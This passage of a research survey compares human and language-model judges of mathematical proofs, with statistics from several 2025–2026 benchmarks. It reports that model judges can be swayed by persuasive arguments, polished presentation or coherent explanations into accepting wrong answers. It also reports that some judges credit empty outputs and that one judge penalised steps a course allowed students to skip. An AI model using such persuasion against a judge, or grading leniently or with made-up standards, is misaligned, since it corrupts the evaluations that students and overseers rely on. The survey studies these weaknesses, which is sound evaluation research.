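Several of the mathematicians in Weber's 2008 study said they read a proof quickly to get the overall idea before going back for the details. Such a first impression would be a natural way for cues to influence a judgment. But on average, the mathematicians at Loughborough didn't look at a proof's last line until half their reading time had passed, and the students didn't until 66% had. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't.

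Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected that the proofs were too short to need skimming. They also reported that 92% of the mathematicians surveyed agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) studied ten mathematicians as each read a research paper of their own choice. The papers ranged from 4 to 53 pages. They counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. None of the ten readings met this criterion.

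These ten were reading to understand a paper, and they may behave differently when deciding whether to accept one. The researchers also allow that "skim" may mean slower reading to mathematicians than to psychologists, possibly even the hour that some of them spent. Still, the mismatch is another reason to doubt, as Nisbett and Wilson did, what judges report about how they judge. Neat typesetting is also visible from the first line, so even a reader who doesn't skim can form an early impression.

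### Missed errors and differing standards

The mathematicians were unanimous on the flawed arguments but disagreed on the others. Seven accepted the original version of the untidy argument and five rejected it, and they split evenly over the integral. Weber had found smaller splits in 2008. His eight mathematicians were unanimous on two of the four arguments about multiples of 3, and one or two dissented on each of the others.

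Inglis and Alcock suggest two explanations for the mathematicians' disagreement. Some may have missed an error that others saw, in which case a short conversation should settle the matter. Or they may have seen the same things but disagreed about what a valid proof needs, which a conversation might not resolve.

The reasons some of them gave aloud suggest that they disagreed partly because they applied different standards. One who rejected the argument about the integral couldn't tell which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential it assumed, but suspected that it would work anyway. Another thought it was probably valid but relied on a lot of unstated calculus. People presumably disagreed for a similar reason about the argument that goes from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n". The step is correct, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but it is also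 most of what the theorem says.

These disagreements are about how much a writer may leave out, and neither side has substituted another question for the question of validity. One mathematician's reason for rejecting the original version of the untidy argument looks more like substitution. He said that it had most of the ingredients of a proof, but in the wrong order and without much explanation. He may have been objecting to the logic, since order matters in a proof, or he may have been judging the presentation when asked about validity.

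Grading adds another source of disagreement, because markers who find the same error can differ over how many points to deduct. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (Moore, 2016), four professors scored seven student proofs out of 10, and their scores differed by at least 3 points on five of them. The professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding mattered most, and gave little weight to notation, layout, grammar and punctuation. They disagreed about how serious an error was and what it revealed about the student's thinking.

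Missed errors seem to matter more among less experienced markers. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) took 30 answers to a hard five-part proof question from a university course. One graduate teaching assistant, one undergraduate teaching assistant and a model judge marked each answer. The judge combined three copies of OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025). Two copies marked the work, and the third chose between them.

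| Share of parts on which both chose the same grade | Quality of solution | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 87% | 95% |
| Graduate assistants and model | 67% | 82% |
| Undergraduate assistants and model | 63% | 79% |

When the two assistants disagreed, often one of them had missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistant did. It also took marks off for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but each agreed with the model only 33% of the time.

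Graders who lower a mark because an answer departs from the instructor's method may be substituting resemblance to a model answer for validity. Insisting on explicit steps is more like a difference in standards. All three pairs agreed more about writing than about solutions. This could be because writing is easier to judge, but the two grading schemes may instead have differed in how finely they divided the work.

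### Model judges on university proofs

In much larger tests, model judges have erred mostly in the other direction. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 problems from ten areas of advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Five models, all released in 2025, attempted each problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs.

The researchers recruited 48 experts with doctorates or doctoral-level training, who spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, giving 0.9 when the only flaw was a small oversight. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass, and 67.7% of the proofs passed.

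Seven model judges then marked the same proofs:

- DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024)
- Qwen 2.5 Max (January 2025)
- Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025)
- Grok 4 (July 2025)
- Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (both November 2025)
- GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025)

Each judge received a marking scheme written for the problem. It had to give its score first and justify it in a separate reply, so writing the justification couldn't help it reach the score.

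Measured against the experts' verdicts, the false acceptance rate ran from 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Gonzalez and colleagues also report how many proofs each judge passed overall. This is enough to work out the share of good proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly failed, and from there d′ and c:

| Judge | False acceptances | Good proofs failed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
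| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% | 1.67 | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.42 | −0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% | 1.30 | −1.32 |

Llama 4 Maverick has a very high false acceptance rate, but its d′ is only slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3's. The main difference between them is that Maverick accepts proofs far more readily. With the same d′ but DeepSeek-V3's threshold for accepting a proof, Maverick would have a false acceptance rate of about 42%.

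Some of these false acceptances are mild. Experts give 0.75 to a proof that is correct except for one isolated mistake, and that score counts as a fail. A judge that gives such a proof 0.9 therefore falsely accepts it, even though its score is only one step higher than the experts'. These values of d′ also don't rule out full replacement, because nobody held the cues constant.

Gonzalez and colleagues checked one cue, the density of LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use for formulae. A proof full of symbols can look rigorous whether or not it is. Density correlated with the scores given by Qwen 2.5 Max (r = 0.169) and Llama 4 Maverick (r = 0.157), but not significantly with those given by GPT-5.2 Pro (r = −0.036). Both positive correlations are small, each accounting for less than 3% of the variation in scores. They are also not adjusted for the experts' scores, so they could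 arise because the denser proofs were better.

In their comments, the judges sometimes describe a serious flaw and then excuse it. One problem required a function with a certain property. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained that the proposed function lacked this property but still awarded 0.5, which might be fair as partial credit.

Other scores are harder to defend. Some files contained only the problem statement and an error message because the solving model had failed to respond. The experts gave these files 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 or 0.5, and in one justification it credited the correct problem context and formatting. This fits the weighting account better than the tie-breaking one, because a file with no proof leaves no doubt for presentation to settle. But the model wrote the justification after the score, so it may not be the real reason.

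### Where models are harsher than experts

Leniency also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower than the experts did, and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 lower. Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro also scored proofs about algorithms slightly lower than the experts did.

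Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept routine steps without seeing them written out, while the models require them. The teaching assistants' study found something similar with o3-mini. But only a handful of the problems seem to have come from complex analysis, so a few unusual proofs could have produced the effect. Even so, a judge's average leniency is a poor guide to how it will treat proofs in a particular field.

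### What a stricter marking scheme changed

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude in *QEDBENCH* that judges are largely insensitive to marking schemes, so more precise instructions may not correct their leniency. The judges marked every proof twice, once with a scheme that allowed an expert's background knowledge and once with a stricter scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at r = 0.69 under the first scheme and r = 0.67 under the second.

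The comparison doesn't quite support that. The experts used only the first scheme, so a judge that followed the second should agree with them less. The correlation barely changed, which could mean that GPT-5.2 Pro ignored the extra rules or that the rules seldom affected a score.

Some judges became stricter. GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, and DeepSeek-V3 wrongly failed 16.1% of good proofs, up from 12.3%. Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed, with a false acceptance rate of 72.1%. Under the stricter scheme, Grok 4, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had false acceptance rates of about 40%, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 59.5%.

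### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted mistakes that should lower the score by a chosen number of points out of 7. Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 solutions. Most of the original wording remains in each one, so polish is little help to a judge in telling them apart.

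They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Oᵢⱼ is how often one marker gives i points and the other gives j to the same solution. Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen if each marker kept the same overall distribution of marks but assigned them to solutions at random. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a 3-point disagreement count nine times as much as a 1-point disagreement.

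Suppose the squared difference between two markers' scores averages 2, and would average 8 if someone shuffled the scores. Then kappa is κ = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Unlike a correlation, kappa also falls when one marker is consistently more generous than the other.

The two experts reached 0.76, and their marks differed by at most one point on 85% of the solutions. No model reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best result was 0.53. The expert and model figures are rough because they rest on 48 solutions to six problems. Human agreement also varies a good deal. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) found kappas from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of people who marked models' answers to 11 graph theory proof problems.

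A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed the planted error, because it may have found the error but deducted too few points. But the drop from below 0.70 to 0.53 suggests that models depend heavily on having a correct solution to compare against, and that they struggle to assess validity when cues don't help.

### Why asking again doesn't help much

Most of the models over-graded when they had the solution and scheme. Ospanov and colleagues tried having each model mark every solution 16 times and taking the most common mark. These are the average errors for four models, in points out of 7, where a positive number means the model was too generous:

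| Model | One attempt | Most common of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | +2.24 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (February 2026) | +1.73 | +1.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | +1.35 | +1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | −0.69 | −0.62 |

Repetition removes only errors that vary between attempts. If a solution deserves 4 points and a model's marks scatter around 6, taking more marks will make the result settle more reliably on 6. The models also ran at a low temperature, which makes repeated answers nearly alike, so their marks had little scatter to remove.

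Whether a model over-grades can also depend on the material it receives with the proof. One configuration of DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) marked solutions an average of 2.07 points out of 7 too high when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, and 2.83 points too low when it had neither. The proofs were the same, so the accompanying material accounted for the entire difference of almost 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) also went from generous to slightly harsh without the material. Perhaps a marking scheme prompts a model to look for steps that earn points, and a flawed solution adapted from a correct one contains plenty of them.

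Combining different models might work better than repeating one, since they may not make the same mistakes. In August, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested this on human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, giving the judges a correct proof and a marking scheme. On 200 sampled solutions, two of three cheap models, GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched human pass/fail decisions about as well as the far more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026.

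On the full set of 1,000, a majority vote of the three cheap models passed 91% of the solutions that humans had passed. Requiring all three to agree reduced false acceptances but rejected more good solutions, as a stricter decision criterion does. Human graders had still failed about one in seven of the solutions that all three models accepted.

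## Notation, layout and fluent style

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which someone reads or grasps something. Clear layout, familiar notation and smooth sentences increase it. People notice that a line was easy to read but not what made it easy, so they may conclude that the line is right.

Ease of reading is some evidence that a statement is true, because familiar statements are easier to read and, on everyday subjects, are probably true more often than unfamiliar ones. But clean typesetting makes a false line as easy to read as a true one. A marker notices how easy a text is to read just by reading it, so ease is accessible enough to serve as a heuristic attribute.

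### Symmetrical dots and misleading grouping

In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) tested whether people treat symmetry as a sign of correctness. In two experiments, participants saw sums made of dot patterns and had to decide quickly whether each was correct. They accepted sums with symmetrical patterns more often, whether or not the sums were correct.

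Participants accepted more wrong sums, as well as more right ones, when the dots were symmetrical. This rules out the explanation that symmetrical dots are easier to count, because better counting would lead people to accept more right sums but fewer wrong ones. A lower decision criterion would produce both increases. Participants had very little time to count, though, so the experiments are a better guide to a marker's first impression of a proof than to a verdict reached after ten minutes with it.

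Layout can also interfere with the check itself. Landy and Goldstone (2007) ran four experiments in which people judged whether algebraic equations were valid by applying the order of operations. The researchers added visual groupings with no mathematical meaning. Spacing, for example, can make "2+3 × 4" look like 5 × 4, although the multiplication comes first and the answer is 14. People were most accurate when the visual grouping matched the mathematical one, and the benefit was larger when the correct answer depended on which operation came first.

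These participants may have been trying to judge validity and misreading the equation, which would not be attribute substitution. So a marker who fails the untidy argument about multiples of 3 may have penalised the mess or lost track of the algebra because of it. Telling the marker to ignore presentation could help only with the first problem.

### What people expect a proof to look like

In *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers*, Martin and Harel (1989) asked 101 trainee primary-school teachers to judge arguments for either a familiar or an unfamiliar statement. An incorrect deductive argument convinced 38% of them when the statement was familiar and 52% when it was unfamiliar. More than 60% accepted a correct deductive argument, and more than half accepted a list of examples as a proof.

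Those percentages don't separate form from content. But Weber reports that the trainees would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format, with statements on the left and reasons on the right, and reject valid proofs written as paragraphs. The two-column format is common in American school geometry, so the trainees had presumably learned that proofs look like that.

In *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra* (2000), Lulu Healy and Celia Hoyles asked nearly 2,500 high-attaining pupils aged 14 and 15 in England and Wales to read several arguments for the same statement. The pupils chose the one closest to what they would write themselves and the one they thought would get the best mark. Many expected an algebraic argument to get the best mark, even when the algebra was nonsense, but few said they would have written the nonsense themselves.

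This is evidence about what pupils think teachers reward, not about what pupils think is valid. A pupil could see that an argument made no sense and still expect it to impress a teacher. The study doesn't show whether the teachers would have been impressed.

Some people seem to find symbols convincing in themselves. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Proof*, a review of research on how students learn to prove things, sorts people by their "proof scheme", meaning the kind of argument that convinces them. Students with a *non-referential symbolic* scheme manipulate symbols without connecting them to quantities, while those with a *referential* scheme can stop at any point in the manipulation and ask what an expression means. The review classes the non-referential scheme as a form of external conviction, along with trust in authority and in the ritual form of a proof. It concludes that external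 conviction and reliance on examples or appearances are the most common schemes among both school and college students.

Mistaken ideas of what a proof is complicate the case for attribute substitution. A trainee teacher who believes that two columns make a proof has answered the question as they understand it, not replaced a hard question with an easier one. The verdict is the same either way, but a prompt to check whether each step follows might help someone who has substituted, and would probably mean little to someone with the mistaken idea.

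### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) on 200 American adults recruited online. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's.

Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation, presented as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and the equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

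The table gives the average advantage of the abstract with the equation. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard deviations in the paper.

| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
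| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson counts medicine among the fields without the effect, but 16 people are too few to tell. The evidence that the effect is absent in mathematics, science and technology is stronger, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. Experience of reading research didn't protect people, since the equation impressed those who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics may protect people with technical degrees, but they differ from others in many ways, and the experiment didn't test the reason.

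Processing fluency is a poor explanation here, because the equation made the abstract harder to read. More likely, people associate equations with rigour, and readers who can't evaluate an equation give the authors the benefit of the doubt. Notation could therefore impress a marker by being easy to follow or by being too hard to follow. An experimenter testing "good notation" as a cue has to specify in advance which of these they mean.

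It is also debatable whether the participants made a mistake. They were asked to rate the quality of the research, and a study that includes a mathematical model might well involve more work than one that doesn't. If they had been asked whether the abstract's conclusions followed from its evidence, the equation should have made no difference.

### Handwriting

*On Writing Legibly* (Greifeneder et al., 2010) reports three experiments in which people rated essays more highly when the handwriting was easier to read, and attributes the difference to processing fluency.

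Their experiments used essays, and the same penalty may not apply to mathematics. It might be smaller for proofs, which give a marker more definite things to check. But poor handwriting can also make a marker misread a proof. If an exponent slips down onto the line, x² becomes x2, and a marker who deducts a point may have misread the algebra rather than disliked the handwriting. A matched pair of proofs would therefore need to differ only in neatness, with every symbol legible in both versions.

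The four professors in Moore's grading study said they gave notation and layout little weight. This is somewhat reassuring, but Nisbett and Wilson found this kind of self-report unreliable.

### Changing the style for a model judge

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, ran something close to a matched-pair test of style. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer once with grammatical errors, once in informal language, and once with phrasing typical of a non-native speaker. One informal answer includes the words "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

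Two models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and Qwen 2.5 72B (September 2024), graded every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style or informal language. They did so anyway in the essays, where the average penalties in points were:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
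| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Llama's penalty for informal language was consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points across the 20 essays. Rewriting an argument in slang may make it less precise, so some of the penalty could be for content. But this explanation is less plausible for the grammatical errors, which both models also penalised.

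In mathematics, the largest average penalties were 0.40 points from Qwen for non-native phrasing and 0.35 from Llama for informal language. Only the Qwen penalty was statistically significant (p = .017). The study made 18 comparisons, so about one would reach p < .05 by chance if style had no effect. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the models graded mathematics and programming fairly regardless of style, and recommend restricting automated grading to objective subjects like these.

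The mathematics results don't support that conclusion because of a *ceiling effect*. The original answers were all written to be correct, and both models scored most of the mathematics at or near the top of the scale in every style. A judge that checked each line would produce those scores, but so would one that looked only for the right number at the end, or one that gave 10 to anything containing an equation.

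The grades give little sign that the models checked the answers closely. The researchers had scored the answers themselves for correctness, completeness and depth of reasoning, and their mathematics scores averaged 9.0. The models' mathematics scores had almost no correlation with theirs (0.00 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen). A low correlation is unsurprising when scores vary so little, but the models still didn't reproduce the researchers' distinctions.

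Twenty questions are too few to rule out a style penalty in mathematics. Llama's results for informal language are compatible with an average penalty of almost a full point. They also vary widely between questions, which suggests that a few informal answers lost several points while most lost little or nothing. Some students could therefore be penalized heavily even if the average penalty is near zero.

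A better test would include incorrect answers, because a study that uses only correct work can reveal unfair penalties for bad style but not false acceptances caused by good style. If each question had a valid and an invalid solution, each written in both a formal and an informal version, an experimenter could calculate d′ within each style and see how far the criterion moved between them. The formal invalid solutions would be the most informative, since a judge that substitutes style for validity should pass them too often.

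### Beginners, experts and models

The clearest effects in humans appear among people who couldn't check the work or had no time to. Reber and colleagues imposed quick decisions, Martin and Harel tested trainee primary teachers, and Eriksson found an advantage for equations mainly among people from non-technical fields. Inglis and Alcock's study fits this pattern, since only undergraduates accepted the original version of the tidy argument about multiples of 3. But none of these experiments tested mathematicians on two versions of the same proof that differed only in polish. A mathematician who referees a hard paper outside their own field may have much the same difficulty checking it as the undergraduates did.

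The results for the two models fit the tie-breaking account, in which style matters mostly when the judge is in doubt. School algebra left the models little doubt, whereas an essay never has a definite right answer. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference between subjects to how subjective the grading is, but it could equally be due to how hard the work is to check. Difficult proofs could help distinguish the two explanations, because their validity is as objective as in school algebra but harder to check. Style should have little effect on their grades if subjectivity explains the difference, and a larger effect if difficulty of checking does.

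Evidence from easy mathematics therefore can't settle how models judge hard mathematics, and the small, unadjusted correlations between typesetting and scores on university proofs can't settle it either. The models that Jadhav and colleagues used are also about two years old. Newer models can check more, so they might rely less on style for any given problem, but people also ask them to judge harder problems.

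### When presentation belongs in the grade

A marker's task sometimes includes judging presentation. A course may teach students to write clearly, and a proof that nobody can follow is of little use. If the marking scheme covers presentation, a marker who deducts points for a muddled layout is applying the scheme.

*ProofRank*, a benchmark from Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measures such qualities separately from correctness. It uses 382 competition problems and compares models' solutions to the same problem in pairs. Three of its measures apply to individual proofs:

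- *Conciseness* is how little text a model can remove from a proof without changing its argument.
- *Computational ease* is how far a proof avoids brute-force calculation.
- *Cognitive simplicity* is how easy the argument is to follow.

Readers can reasonably have different preferences on each of these. An expert may want a compressed proof, while a student may want a fuller one. A proof that relies on heavy calculation may be tedious but less likely to skip a step. That is a good reason for a marking scheme to state who the proof is for.

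Petrov and colleagues compare two solutions only if both are correct. They explain that models often produce elegant but wrong proofs when they fail to solve a problem, and that these would inflate the ratings of weaker models. When they removed the restriction, the five most accurate models lost rating points in 18 of 20 cases, and the other eight gained them in 26 of 32.

The change was large enough to reverse some comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93.4% of the problems, and Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, solved 34.3%. Their ratings on correct solutions imply that GPT-5.6 Sol would beat Step-3.5-Flash in about 76% of comparisons on computational ease. With wrong solutions included, it would win only about 35%.

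The reversal is even clearer for simplicity. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and cognitive simplicity is 0.22 when only correct solutions are rated. With wrong solutions included, it is −0.77, so the models with the simplest arguments tended to be the least accurate. These correlations compare models, so they don't measure the cue validity of simplicity for individual proofs. But they are a reason not to assume that a proof that is easy to follow is more likely to be right.

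Writers can also change these qualities without changing much else. When Petrov and colleagues asked models for simpler or harder arguments, or for less or more calculation, the style usually changed as requested. The median change in accuracy was between −2.3 and +0.5 percentage points, although each instruction lowered at least one model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

A single score for reasoning and presentation makes substitution hard to see. Suppose a marker gives up to 7 points for reasoning and 3 for presentation but reports only the total. The untidy but valid argument about multiples of 3 gets 7 for reasoning and 0 for presentation. The tidy but invalid one deserves 3 for presentation and perhaps 1 for its correct algebra. If its neatness leads the marker to give it 4 for reasoning instead of 1, it also totals 7, because the marker has rewarded neatness in both scores.

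Reporting the two scores separately would at least expose the 4, so someone could ask why the reasoning earned it. It wouldn't prevent the mistake, because an impression of neatness can still influence the reasoning score. Judging correctness first, as *ProofRank* does, doesn't prevent it either if the first judge is unreliable. Petrov and colleagues used the model GPT-OSS-120B to check that each solution reached the known answer and justified its steps. On a sample of 200 solutions, about one in fifteen of its verdicts was wrong.

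## Completeness, length and added explanations

A proof is complete if its steps cover everything the theorem claims. It looks complete if it contains the parts readers expect, such as an assumption, some cases, a calculation for each case and a conclusion. A reader can see in a few seconds that these parts are there, but has to do some mathematics to find out whether they cover the whole theorem.

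Here is another argument that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is:

> *Assumption.* Suppose n is not a multiple of 3. We show that n² is not a multiple of 3 either.
>
> *Case 1: n is one more than an even multiple of 3.* Then n = 6j + 1, and n² = 36j² + 12j + 1 = 3(12j² + 4j) + 1.
>
> *Case 2: n is one more than an odd multiple of 3.* Then n = 6j + 4, and n² = 36j² + 48j + 16 = 3(12j² + 16j + 5) + 1.
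>
> *Conclusion.* In both cases n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so it is not a multiple of 3. ∎

The tidy argument's two cases cover only 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. They leave out 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on, which are half of the numbers that aren't multiples of 3, even though every equation is correct and every heading has something under it. The untidy argument has no headings, but its two cases cover all the numbers that aren't multiples of 3.

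A generous marker might call this a small omission, because the square of 3k + 2 also leaves remainder 1. With 4 in place of 3, however, the same headings lead to a false theorem. The calculations are still correct, but the missing numbers now include 2, whose square is a multiple of 4. The two versions look alike, so the marker has to work out what is missing to tell how serious the gap is.

### How an automatic grader gives too much credit

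Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, studied mistakes of this kind. They built ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof out of 7. When two experts marked the same proof, their scores differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

The team then compared ways of using a language model as a marker. The best, ProofGrader, has OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) mark each proof five times, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median score. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

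To see where it went wrong, the team read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs missed the expert score by two points or more. They found three patterns of over-crediting:

- *A structure that matches the marking scheme.* One solution had all the expected sections, but it rewrote a key condition incorrectly and so claimed that a whole range of values worked when it didn't.
- *A fatal gap treated as a small omission.* Another solution claimed that a certain quantity was never negative. The claim is false and the whole method depends on it. In such cases ProofGrader often treats the claim as true but insufficiently justified.
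- *A polished framework with unchecked conditions.* A third solution built an elaborate argument about paths without checking that the paths don't cross, which the argument requires.

These mistakes look like attribute substitution, but ProofGrader was too harsh about as often as it was too generous. It over-credited 10.8% of solutions by more than one point and under-credited 12.2%. If it scored proofs mainly on how complete they looked, its mistakes on fluent, well-organised proofs should mostly be generous. Some of its harsh marks had other causes, such as penalising a false start that the writer had already abandoned or taking points off twice for one flaw. The three patterns are also interpretations of individual cases, since nobody changed the presentation of a proof while keeping its logic fixed.

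The reference solution and marking scheme probably protect ProofGrader to some extent. On average, o3's scores were almost exactly right when it had both, but 0.92 points too high when it had neither. Without them, it over-scored weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points, but gave strong proofs (worth 5 to 7) about 0.8 points less than it did with them. Removing the materials therefore made o3 more generous overall and worse at telling good proofs from bad ones.

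Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the materials differed most. They report that 80% combined "sophisticated presentation" with fundamental logical errors. In one case o3 gave a proof 7 points without the materials and 1 with them. The 80% is hard to interpret without a base rate. If most proofs by language models have a sophisticated presentation, most proofs in any sample will have one, even if presentation has no effect on the marker.

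### The same answer with different explanations

An experiment from October 2026 did hold the work fixed. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer. The main set of their benchmark, JUPE ("Judge Under Plausible Explanation"), has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini supplied one answer to each question, and 96 of the answers were wrong and 84 right.

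Fourteen judges from five model families rated each answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. They had no reference answer. The experimenters changed only the text that accompanied the answer:

- nothing
- a plain explanation of 80 to 100 words, written to justify the answer
- the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini produced along with the answer
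- a deliberately persuasive argument, using one of 41 techniques such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts
- generic text about "key visual elements" that would fit any picture
- the reasoning from a different question on a similar subject

The table gives averages for the 14 judges. Changes in the decision criterion (c, where a lower value means readier acceptance) and discriminability (d′) are relative to the condition with no text.

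| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

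Judges rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with a plain explanation (a drop of 12.7 percentage points) or a persuasive argument (12.5 points). Accuracy fell by only two points or less, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers. None of the average changes in d′ was distinguishable from zero, although the margins of error (about ±0.2 for plain explanations) do not rule out a modest change.

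Three models rated how much persuasive language each technique produced, and these ratings did not correlate with how far the technique lowered rejection. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, so adding an explanation was not enough by itself. Judges rejected fewer answers when the explanation made a coherent case for the particular answer. They may therefore have been judging whether the explanation supported the answer, when they should have judged whether the picture did.

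They still used the picture, though. When the experimenters swapped it for a blank image, d′ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. This rules out full replacement for most of them. Weighting fits the results better than tie-breaking, because explanations also overturned firm verdicts. When wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" came with a plausible explanation, the judge accepted 36% to 39% of them, compared with 10% when they came with generic text. If explanations only broke ties, they shouldn't change firm rejections, unless the judges say "definitely" when they are unsure.

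The effect was smaller on a second set of 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time. They rejected 84% of planted wrong answers without persuasive arguments and 77% with them. Even GPT-5.4 mini, which answered 98.5% of these questions correctly, had a rejection rate about 7 percentage points lower with persuasive arguments.

### Two exceptions and five remedies

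The eight judges with downloadable weights lost about 20 points on average. Four of the six commercial judges lost 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they had no added text and between 63.5% and 67.7% when they had an explanation. Its criterion became stricter by about 0.12 with any of the explanations and by the same amount with generic text, so the content seems to have had little influence on its judgments.

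GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, mainly because it became better at separating right from wrong answers. Its d′, which measures this ability, rose by between 0.22 and 0.50 with an explanation, but also by 0.29 with generic text, which contains no information about the answer. Some of these increases could be noise, since a d′ based on 180 answers has a standard error of about 0.2. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, Luna's rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% when it saw a plain explanation.

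Cai and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the prompt. These are averages for ten judges, with persuasive arguments in every row but the first:

| Added sentence | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
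| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
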